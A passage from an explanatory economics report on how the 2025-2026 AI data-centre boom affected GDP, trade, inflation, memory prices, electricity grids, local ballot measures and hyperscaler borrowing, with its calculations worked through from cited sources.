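| 2027, if it reaches Fitzgerald's $1 trillion | $1,000 billion | +$270 billion | +0.8% |
| 2027, if it falls to $500 billion | $500 billion | −$230 billion | −0.7% |

If spending stays level, the firms buy as much equipment and employ as many builders as in 2026, but their spending adds nothing to growth. Even a rise to $1 trillion would add slightly less to growth than the 2026 increase did.

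The table shows demand before subtracting imports and spending abroad. If three-quarters of the extra $320 billion goes to American sites, that is $240 billion. Computing hardware is about 58% of the cost by Bernstein's rack prices, so if all of it is imported, imports take up $140 billion. That leaves $100 billion of American production, about 0.3% of GDP. The true figure is probably lower, because official growth rates are adjusted for price changes and some of the $320 billion only pays for higher memory prices.

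GDP also does not subtract depreciation, the loss of value as equipment wears out, so replacing a worn-out server counts as much as adding a new one. Because accelerators last four to six years, a rising share of future spending will only maintain existing capacity, and the country's income after depreciation will rise by less than GDP.

Later rounds of spending can add to the total, an effect economists call the multiplier. For example, an electrician who works on a data centre in Texas spends her wages locally, which creates income for others. Chinn expects the multiplier to be small for most AI equipment, with construction of data centres and power stations as the main exception.

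### Did AI drive nearly all American growth in early 2025?

Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in American demand in the first half of 2025. Paul Krugman wrote that the AI boom was driving "most, possibly all" of recent growth. J.P. Morgan attributed 1.1 percentage points of growth to AI-related capital spending, more than to consumer spending.

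Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, tested these claims against the national accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They took official figures for investment in computers, related equipment and software and subtracted imports of similar products. The results below are annual rates, which show the change if a quarter's pace lasted a full year.

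| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in investment in computers | 104% | 62% | 46% |
| Growth in imports of computers | 236% | 47% | 24% |
| GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Contribution of technology investment, net of imports (percentage points) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of consumer spending (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Before imports are subtracted, technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues put its net share of growth over the nine months at around 20%, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15%. Either share is large for a category that makes up about 4% of GDP, but consumer spending contributed more in every quarter. The investment bank Evercore ISI reached similar net figures for the first half of the year. If it had not subtracted imports,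 it would have put AI's share at 70%.

Furman's percentage is so high partly because total growth was so low. Companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect, and GDP as then measured fell in the first quarter. Growth averaged only 1.6% over the half-year, which made any growing category's share look large. The government has since revised growth to 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). With those figures, Furman's 92% would fall to about 72%, even before removing imports.

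The import-adjusted figures have weaknesses too. A company may import servers in one quarter and install them in the next, so the rush to beat tariffs probably made the first-quarter contribution look too small and the second-quarter one too large. Households also buy some imported computers, and subtracting those from business investment makes the adjustment too large. Carpinelli and colleagues add that the accounts may miss American income from hardware made abroad. When a Taiwanese factory makes a chip that Nvidia designed, Nvidia's profit belongs in American GDP, but statisticians may not fully record it as an export of services. Bernstein estimated that this profit is 29% of the cost of a data centre, so the omission could be large.

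Measuring what industries produce, instead of what buyers spend, gives a higher figure. By this method, technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. This includes computing services sold from existing data centres, but also much technology work unrelated to AI. Even this broad measure gives less than half the figure Furman claimed.

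None of these calculations shows how the economy would have fared without the boom. Some builders and engineers would have found other work, and some lenders other borrowers, which would have made up part of the loss. On the other hand, rising AI share prices made many households richer, and their extra spending was counted in the accounts as consumer spending rather than AI investment.

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. That was the fastest pace in three years. A month earlier the bureau had estimated 3.4%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributed much of the revision to new, lower figures for software prices, which meant that the same dollars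 had bought more software. The revision is therefore weak evidence of how many data centres were built that summer.

### Trade in AI goods

World trade grew 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, while trade in AI goods grew 29%. Without AI goods, world trade would have grown only 4.6%. Silvana Tenreyro, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave these figures in October 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026). AI goods therefore accounted for about 45% of the growth (3.7 of the 8.3 percentage points).

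A category growing 29% must have made up about 13% to 15% of world trade at the start to contribute that much. Global goods trade is worth about $24 trillion a year, so AI goods would be worth more than $3 trillion, over three times Goldman Sachs' estimate of all AI investment in 2026. The IMF's category probably includes many chips and computers that have little to do with AI. Trade figures also count the same part each time it crosses a border. A memory chip may travel from South Korea to Taiwan for packaging, then to Mexico inside an accelerator, and on to Texas in a finished server.

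The place that ships a server may therefore earn only a small part of its price. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the value of American server imports nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2025, and that most of them came from Mexico and Vietnam. But a Mexican factory has to import the accelerators first, and those imports are subtracted from Mexican GDP just as the finished servers are subtracted from American GDP, leaving Mexico with the value of the assembly work. Almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea, where companies make the chips, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

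Buyers are just as concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for more than three-quarters of net AI-related imports in 2025. American purchases were still rising in late 2026, and the US goods deficit widened from $135.1 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October. Imports of capital goods, which include servers, rose in October, though the early figures do not separate AI equipment from other machinery.

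### Gains and losses by country

In October, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.0% to 3.1%, mostly because of AI investment. It raised its forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand in particular, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). South Korea sells memory, Malaysia packages and tests chips, Mexico assembles servers, and Thailand makes disk drives and circuit boards. These countries export most of what they make for AI, so spending on data centres elsewhere adds to their GDP.

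The forecasts for larger economies show how AI demand combined with other influences:

| Economy | Forecast growth in 2026 | Change since July (points) | Main influences named by the IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 7.0% | +0.6 | Domestic demand, services, AI investment |
| Britain | 1.3% | +0.3 | Larger AI investment |
| Euro area | 1.1% | +0.2 | AI investment, supplies for AI hardware such as German chemicals, defence spending |
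| United States | 2.3% | 0 | Consumption, tax cuts and AI investment, offset by AI imports |
| China | 4.5% | −0.1 | High oil prices and weak domestic demand, despite strong exports |
| Saudi Arabia | −3.3% | −5.0 | War |

Growth also came from fewer economies. In October, 32 accounted for 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in April. AI explains only part of this change, because the number falls both when the leading economies grow faster and when the others slow down. The IMF had cut its forecasts for 47% of economies since April, in many cases because of the war.

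The worst-placed countries outside the war zone import energy and sell little to the AI industry. They include many low-income countries, which face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). A country that pays more for oil needs more dollars, so its currency tends to fall, which makes its other imports more expensive. AI spending can make this worse if it raises world interest rates and electronics prices, because these countries pay those costs without earning more from exports.

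The IMF expects the UAE's economy to shrink by 3.9% in 2026. Building the country's AI campus could not make up for the disruption to oil exports. The first phase costs $30 billion, but most of the campus's cost is imported equipment, so the construction adds much less than that to Emirati GDP.

### How the energy shock and AI demand offset each other

Before the war with Iran, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. The strait's closure reduced the supply of oil and gas and raised their prices. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41% more than in 2025, and $87.39 in 2027. It also assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027.

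The IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 points in 2026 if nobody had adjusted. Gulf states rerouted some exports, producers elsewhere pumped more, and buyers drew down their stocks. The world economy also uses less oil per dollar of output than it once did. These factors reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. Petya Koeva Brooks, a deputy research director at the IMF, said separately that growth would have been 2.5% without them, which is consistent with the 0.6-point difference.

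The boost from AI was probably about as large as the remaining loss. One country's imports are another's exports, so for the world as a whole only the increase in spending matters. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment at about $1 trillion in 2026, or 0.9% of world GDP. If it grew as fast as the four hyperscalers' capex, it rose by about $440 billion, or 0.4% of world GDP. The net boost was smaller, because some of that rise reflects higher prices and some of the spending displaced other investment, but it might still cancel most of the war's 0.3-point effect.

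The war's drag on growth and the boost from AI demand offset each other only in the world total. A chip exporter such as South Korea can use its extra earnings to pay for expensive oil, but a poor energy importer has no such income. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the IMF described growth as "being reallocated" between countries according to their exposure to the war and to AI demand.

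The war and AI demand both push prices up. Expensive oil raises the cost of transport and electricity, while AI spending increases demand for chips, power and skilled workers. A central bank facing only an oil shock may leave interest rates alone, because expensive fuel already slows the economy. It has more reason to raise rates when strong investment keeps the economy growing.

Economists at Moody's Analytics warned that a long war could also "puncture" the AI boom itself by raising energy costs and interest rates, according to Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). The boost from AI would then shrink as the damage from the war grew.

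### Inflation and interest rates

The IMF expects world inflation to rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 4.7% in 2026 and return to 4.1% in 2027. A 41% rise in oil prices probably explains most of the increase, though the IMF also expects the AI investment surge to keep upward pressure on prices.

American inflation is harder to attribute to oil alone. In October 2026, consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year before, and 3.3% higher excluding food and energy. In the third quarter, spending by American households and businesses on final goods and services rose at an annual rate of 5.8%, while domestic output rose 4.3%. When demand grows faster than output, imports fill some of the gap and prices tend to rise.

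AI also raised demand through the stock market. Consumer spending grew at a rate of 4.2%, mostly because of higher-income households whose shares had gained value before the autumn sell-off, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Christopher Rupkey, chief economist at FWDBONDS, argued that demand now mattered more than tariffs or energy. But prices excluding food and energy rose at an annual rate of only 2.5% in the third quarter, which suggests that much of the 3.3% came from increases earlier in the year. The figures do not separate AI's share from that of tariffs, tax cuts and fuel costs passed on by businesses.

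By late November, economists expected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise interest rates in December and again in early 2027. The IMF did not expect inflation excluding food and energy to return to 2% in the United States or the euro area until mid-2028. Tenreyro urged central banks to tighten policy.

Higher interest rates affect other investment more than AI. If the cost of borrowing rises from 6% to 7%, the yearly cost of a house financed over 30 years rises by about 11%, according to the capital recovery formula that Epoch AI uses for data centres. The yearly cost of a server with a five-year life rises by less than 3%, because most of the payment covers the server's rapid loss of value. A company that expects large profits from AI can also absorb the increase more easily than a family with a mortgage.

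US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while housing investment fell 3.3%, its sixth fall in seven quarters, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). In each of the first three quarters of 2025, technology contributed slightly more than the whole rise in private investment, so all other private investment combined shrank.

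Rainey (2026) wrote in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres had squeezed out home building, an effect economists call crowding out. This could happen through interest rates, or because data-centre developers hire electricians and buy materials that house builders need. The quarterly figures show only that investment in data centres rose while investment in housing fell. High mortgage rates explain weak housing more directly, and government borrowing and war-related inflation also raised those rates. AI spending probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

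### Spending now and productivity later

The effects described so far come from the demand for workers and equipment created by building new data centres. They would happen even if the data centres did nothing useful. Any gain in productivity, or output per hour worked, comes later and depends on whether people use AI to produce more.

Selling AI services also adds to GDP before productivity changes. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign customer's cloud rental counts as an export. If OpenAI rents computing to train a model, statisticians can record the cost as investment in research. But when a car maker buys AI services, they are a cost of making cars and raise GDP only if the company makes more or better cars from the same resources.

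Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to add roughly as much to GDP each year as the data centres cost to build. They estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and about $190,000 a year to run. It would rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, enough to pay for itself within a year.

That is probably too optimistic, because the rents are advertised prices for short-term use. At $6.6 million a rack, a one-gigawatt site with 5,900 racks would earn about $39 billion a year. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt each year. At that price, a site costing $35–45 billion pays for itself in roughly three or four years and adds about a third of its construction cost to GDP each year. Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledged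 that large customers get discounts but did not expect the discounts to change the estimate radically.

A lasting productivity gain, unlike the construction boom, would ease inflation, because firms could produce more with the same workers and supply would rise to meet demand. Tenreyro said that if the boom continued without productivity gains, growth would benefit less and inflation would be higher. The IMF also modelled faster AI adoption and investment, and found that world GDP could be 0.6% higher by 2029, with most of the gain going to the United States and China. In its opposite scenario, disappointing productivity leads companies to cut AI investment and world output falls.

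The productivity gains need not go to the countries that gained from the hardware. South Korea and Taiwan earn money when someone buys a server, whether or not it proves useful. A Kenyan company that rents an AI model could become more productive even if Kenya never makes a chip or builds a data centre, provided the company can afford the service and has reliable electricity.

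## Late 2025 to 2026: shortages of memory, electricity and equipment

Much of what South Korea earned from the AI boom in 2026 came from higher prices. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer and phone, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year before, while shipments had grown only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price had therefore risen about 4.5-fold. Makers of phones, PCs and cars also had to pay more for memory. Meanwhile, data-centre developers were competing with households for electricity and with utilities for turbines and transformers.

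### How AI takes memory from other buyers

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same factories, but HBM needs more silicon wafer to store each bit. Vertical connections take up space on each chip in a stack, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 1% chance of such a fault, about 11% of stacks would fail.

A bit of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). This ratio rises with each generation of HBM. By May 2026, a Micron executive said it was more than three to one, as Otto reported in *Micron* (2026).

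If a factory that makes only ordinary DRAM moves 10% of its wafers to HBM, its ordinary output falls by 10%. The HBM wafers yield a third as many bits as before, or 3.3% of the original total, so the factory makes 6.7% fewer bits. If they yielded a quarter as many, the HBM would add only 2.5%, and total output would fall by 7.5%.

Total memory output still grew because manufacturers keep fitting more bits on each wafer. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more memory in 2026 than in 2025, but customers wanted far more.

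Cloud companies were also buying standard DRAM for general-purpose servers, which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) need as well as accelerators. By late 2025, large extra orders for server memory were driving up contract prices, according to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service. Phone and PC makers lost supply both because factories switched wafers to HBM and because servers took more of the remaining standard DRAM.

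### Why prices rose so steeply

Memory makers could not expand quickly because they were short of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where they make chips. In December 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027. A second Idaho factory was to start by the end of 2028, and one in New York would add supply from 2030.

With supply nearly fixed, the price has to rise until buyers cut their purchases enough to match it. Few can easily do so, because a phone needs a certain amount of memory to run its software, and a cloud company loses more by leaving a data centre idle than by overpaying for parts. If a 10% price rise cuts purchases by only about 2%, and customers want 20% more memory at the old price than factories can make, the price must rise to about 2.5 times its old level. If the same 10% rise cut purchases by about 9%, a 20% increase would be enough.

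Most large customers buy at contract prices, which they negotiate every quarter or fix in longer agreements. The table gives TrendForce's figures for ordinary DRAM. Those for the last quarter of 2025 come from DRAMeXchange, and those for the first quarter of 2026 from its *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* gives the second-quarter figures. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives those for the third and fourth quarters, except third-quarter revenue, which is from a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

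| Quarter | Change in contract price from previous quarter | Type of figure | Revenue of the whole DRAM industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Outcome | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | Outcome | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | Forecast | about $155 billion (calculated from Q3) |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast | – |

Together, the first four increases raise the price to between 5 and 5.7 times its level in the third quarter of 2025. Counterpoint's figures show a smaller rise, probably because they include HBM, and customers had bought much of that at prices agreed in advance. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, a Chinese report, gives steeper rises of about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third. Those rises are hard to reconcile with the revenue figures, because they would mean that shipments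 fell by about 11% in each quarter.

Even TrendForce slightly underestimated how much memory prices would rise in the worst quarter, the first of 2026. In February, its *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that prices would rise 90–95% for ordinary DRAM, at least double for PC memory, and rise 55–60% for flash memory, which stores files when the power is off.

The cloud companies' own budgets grew as a result. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high, because it implies that spending on everything else would fall that year. Yet TrendForce also expects AI server shipments to grow almost 36% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). At the time of the August estimate,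 TrendForce expected the companies' total capex to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If capex in 2025 is set at 100, it would reach 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, while the part not spent on memory would fall from 105 to 95.

In the same forecast, AI server revenue grows from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027. The number of servers grows by 36%, so revenue per server rises by about 41%. Some of the increase reflects larger and more capable machines, but TrendForce attributes part of it to shortages and expensive memory.

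### Phones, PCs and cars

In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial, its consumer brand of memory and storage, to free supply for larger customers. In February 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13% that year. By October, according to Evertiq, PC brands were fitting smaller storage drives in mainstream models, and phone makers were using storage chips they already had in stock and buying only enough to keep their suppliers.

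Micron's results suggest that the cloud companies behind the shortage faced smaller price rises than most other customers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* gives the operating margin (the share of revenue left after all operating costs) of each of Micron's four units for the quarter to early September 2026. The last column shows the price rises that the change in margin would imply if costs per bit had stayed the same.

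| Micron unit | Margin a year earlier | Margin in 2026 | Implied price, as a multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs | 29% | 88% | 5.9 |
| Core data centre | 25% | 85% | 5.0 |
| Cars and embedded devices | 20% | 79% | 3.8 |
| Cloud | 48% | 76% | 2.2 |

These multiples are rough, because costs per bit usually fall over time and the mix of products changes. But the difference between cloud and consumer customers is large, because by December 2025 Micron had agreed the price and volume of all its HBM for 2026, before most of the price increase. The phone and PC unit was also the only one of the four that shipped less memory than in the previous quarter.

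Cars often use older types of DRAM, and the three largest manufacturers have been switching their factories to newer types. Smaller manufacturers have filled part of the gap at much higher prices. Revenue at Nanya, a Taiwanese company that specialises in older types, rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026. Memory is a small part of the cost of a car, so car makers can usually absorb the higher price if they can find the chips. The Micron figures are evidence of higher costs for car makers, but they do not show that anyone built fewer cars.

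The evidence on PCs is also incomplete. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences for new PCs and from its own devices fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), which attributes the fall to memory prices. But the comparison is with a strong quarter, when many people were replacing their PCs because Microsoft was about to end support for Windows 10.

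### Memory supply at the end of 2026

By the autumn DRAM prices were still rising, but more slowly. Long-term agreements that cap the price covered nearly half of DRAM purchases, and PC and phone makers could pay little more. In November TrendForce forecast that prices would rise another 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year before.

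Micron expected supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 and could not say when the shortage would end. It still expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20%. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited unnamed industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over two or three quarters. Both forecasts could be right if the sources meant only the memory available to customers without long-term agreements. Those customers would include many smaller electronics companies. TrendForce has also warned that the supply of PC memory could fall in 2027.

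### Electricity, turbines and transformers

Electricity is harder to move than memory, so its shortages are regional. The clearest example is PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year from June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and the next two auctions ended at the legal maximum. The second, held in December 2025, set a price of $333.44 for the year from June 2027, but PJM still bought about 6.6 gigawatts less than its reliability target.

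For a household that needs 2 kilowatts when demand peaks, the capacity charge is about $21 a year at a price of $28.92 and about $243 a year at $333.44, an increase of about $18 a month.

Higher prices should attract new power stations, but developers have to wait for equipment. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of gas turbine orders and reservations, or about four years of work at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in mid-2026. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that the average wait for a large power transformer was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. In 2024 Epoch AI had thought that two years was the upper end of the range.

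A new data centre also needs permission to connect to the grid, and the queues are long partly because applying costs little. Developers often apply in several places when they plan to build only one data centre. By late 2025 large customers had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for more than 200 gigawatts of connections, more than twice its record demand. In Ohio, the utility AEP had about 30 gigawatts of data-centre requests. Requests fell to about 13 gigawatts after regulators allowed it to charge large new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less.

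### Do data centres raise household bills?

PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion, or 40%, of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction. For the household above, that is about $8 a month. The calculation includes data centres not yet built, because PJM buys capacity for forecast demand, so customers can pay for a project that never opens.

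However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand was growing. Much of a bill pays for wires and power stations that cost nearly the same however much electricity people use, so a new customer can lower everyone else's bill by sharing those costs.

The two findings are compatible. The Berkeley study covered 2019 to 2024, when many grids had spare capacity. PJM's prices are high because its grid has run out of spare capacity, so each new customer raises the price for all the others. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) links data centres to "skyrocketing utility prices nationwide", a broader claim than this evidence supports. Fuel, storm repairs and the replacement of old power lines have also raised bills, including in places with few data centres. The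 effect in PJM is well supported, and it may spread as other grids run out of spare capacity.

If a utility builds a substation for one data centre and charges all its customers for it, household bills rise even when power is plentiful. Ohio's minimum charge shifts some of the risk of paying for such equipment to the data centre.

### Texas and the November ballots

Texas had been one of the easiest places to build. A law of June 2025 made it somewhat harder by charging large new customers for grid studies and allowing ERCOT to cut their supply in an emergency. In early 2026 ERCOT proposed studying connection requests in batches, because each new request had been changing the results for requests already in the queue.

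In November 2026 Texans elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). She was due to take office in January 2027, and a full pause on approvals would probably need support from the legislature or the state's utility commission. Even the prospect of a pause matters to lenders, because Texas has some of the largest projects in the country, including OpenAI's Abilene campus.

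On the same day, 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Mother Jones reported that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data-centre development. FOX 2 Detroit cited a consultancy's higher count of 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

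Many of these measures are narrower than bans, although some accounts describe them all that way. National Law Review found that the most common type, especially in the Midwest, caps a site's electrical demand, usually at 25 megawatts. That is enough to power about 11,000 of Nvidia's recent accelerators, and is one-fortieth of the demand of a one-gigawatt site. Other measures require a public vote on large projects or pause approvals for as little as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

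Voters worried about water, noise and the loss of farmland as well as their utility bills. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people raised utility bills and data centres "almost every time" he knocked on a door. Voters in both parties opposed data centres, and a majority of Republicans opposed new ones in their own communities.

The measures will probably do more to delay and move projects than to reduce the national total. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and developers can apply in another town. But moving requires new permits and often a new place in the queue for a grid connection. Owners of approved sites gain, because rivals find it harder to build and rents may rise. Further votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December.

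### How delay reached Microsoft

Microsoft rents some of its computing from neoclouds, so it depends on their construction schedules as well as its own. Late deliveries of this rented capacity kept Microsoft's capital spending below expectations in the third quarter of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*.

Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex and records them when it can start using the equipment, so the delay moved some reported spending into a later quarter. Microsoft cut its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*, and its finance chief expected some of the missing capacity in the first half of 2027.

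A delay costs the supplier money immediately. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion at 10% to buy accelerators and then waits three months for a building with power. It pays $25 million in interest while earning no rent. If the chips have a useful life of five years, it also loses a twentieth of that life, worth about $50 million. IREN, another neocloud, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annual revenue into 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

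Microsoft did not say why its suppliers were late. Mint suggested electricity shortages and local opposition as causes, which had delayed other projects, but late chips or faulty cooling could also have caused the delay. The shortfall was only about a tenth of the planned spending.

### How long each response takes

| Response | Shortage it eases | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a data centre's power use at peak times | Grid capacity | Months, where grid rules allow |
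| Small gas turbines, engines and batteries on site | Electricity | Months to about two years |
| Accelerators that use less memory | HBM | About a year |
| New memory factories | All memory | Mid-2027 to after 2030 |
| Large gas power stations | Electricity | Four years or more for new turbine orders |
| New transmission lines | Grid capacity | About ten years |

The fastest response is to make better use of existing equipment. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use at times of greatest strain. A data centre can do this by postponing some calculations or running on batteries. The owner loses some computing time, which is expensive when every accelerator is busy.

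Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but can create other problems. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 after about four months of work, and used mobile gas turbines for much of its power. Local groups objected to the pollution and the lack of public oversight. Mother Jones traces the national movement against data centres largely to that dispute, so the project may have made permits harder to get elsewhere. Small turbines also burn more fuel per unit of electricity than large power stations.

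Chip designers can use less memory too. Nvidia was considering eight-layer stacks of HBM instead of 12-layer ones for its future Rubin Ultra accelerator, according to IT之家. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM could equip 50% more of them. But the memory would cost 10–20% more per bit, because the cost of each stack's base chip would be spread over fewer layers. Developers would also need more accelerators to hold a large model.

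### When new supply arrives too late

Memory makers decide how much capacity to add while prices are high, but the new factories open years later. Suppose, as before, that a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 2%. Supply is 100 and customers would buy 120 at the old price, so the price rises to 2.5 times its old level. Manufacturers respond by expanding supply to 130. If demand at the old price has slipped about 8%, to 110, by the time the factories open, the shortage becomes a glut and the price falls to about 43% of its old level.

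The memory industry has been through several cycles of shortage and glut. After the shortages of the pandemic years, demand for phones and PCs fell just after manufacturers had expanded, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year. Demand for gas turbines also collapsed after American power companies ordered far more around 2000 than they needed, which helps explain why turbine makers are now expanding cautiously despite long queues.

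Micron can still slow its expansion if demand weakens. Most of the increase in its planned spending for fiscal 2027 is for construction, mainly of cleanroom space that will open in late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. Micron can finish the buildings and delay installing the machines. Its long-term agreements also make future orders easier to predict, but they protect Micron only while its customers can pay, and many of its largest customers depend on the AI boom.

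Memory manufacturers also have reason to keep building even when they suspect a glut is coming. A company that holds back loses customers to its rivals if demand stays strong, and it still faces low prices if they overbuild. If a glut came, cheap memory would help phone and PC makers, but not those that had already gone out of business or cancelled products.

Surplus power stations are harder to deal with because they last 25 years or more. If a utility builds one for a data centre that closes or never opens, its other customers may have to cover the cost. A minimum payment like Ohio's reduces that risk while the contract runs, which is at most 12 years.

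## 2025 to October 2026: borrowing and interlinked deals

A minimum-payment rule or a long-term supply contract protects a utility or a memory maker only while the customer can pay. In October 2025, the risk that customers would be unable to pay seemed small. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that the AI boom "is not financed by debt" and that a market fall would therefore mainly hurt shareholders, according to Michael West Media's *AI investment boom could lead to bust, IMF warns*.

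He also thought the boom was still fairly small. AI-related investment had grown by less than 0.4% of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% during the internet boom of 1995 to 2000 (Carrier Management, 2025). Neither point stayed true for long. Goldman Sachs, using a wider definition, put AI investment at 1.8% of American GDP in 2026, and by then much of the money was borrowed.

### From profits to bonds

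Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first negative figure in its 22 years as a public company. In the third quarter it was minus $9.07 billion, while analysts had expected it to be close to zero, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Alphabet still reported a net profit of $26.17 billion for that quarter. It pays for servers upfront but spreads their cost over several years when it calculates profit, so it can report a large profit while spending more cash than it brings in.

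Such a company can spend its savings, sell shares or borrow, and the hyperscalers increasingly borrowed. In 2024 they issued under 1% of investment-grade bonds, those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. By October 2026 their share was 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) counted over $200 billion of hyperscaler bonds in the American market from the start of 2026 to mid-November. This made the hyperscalers rivals of the banks and other finance companies that usually issue the most bonds.

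Investors who track a bond index have to buy these bonds whatever they think of AI. Their exposure grows slowly, because 10% of new issues is a much smaller share of all outstanding bonds. But hyperscalers already account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run.

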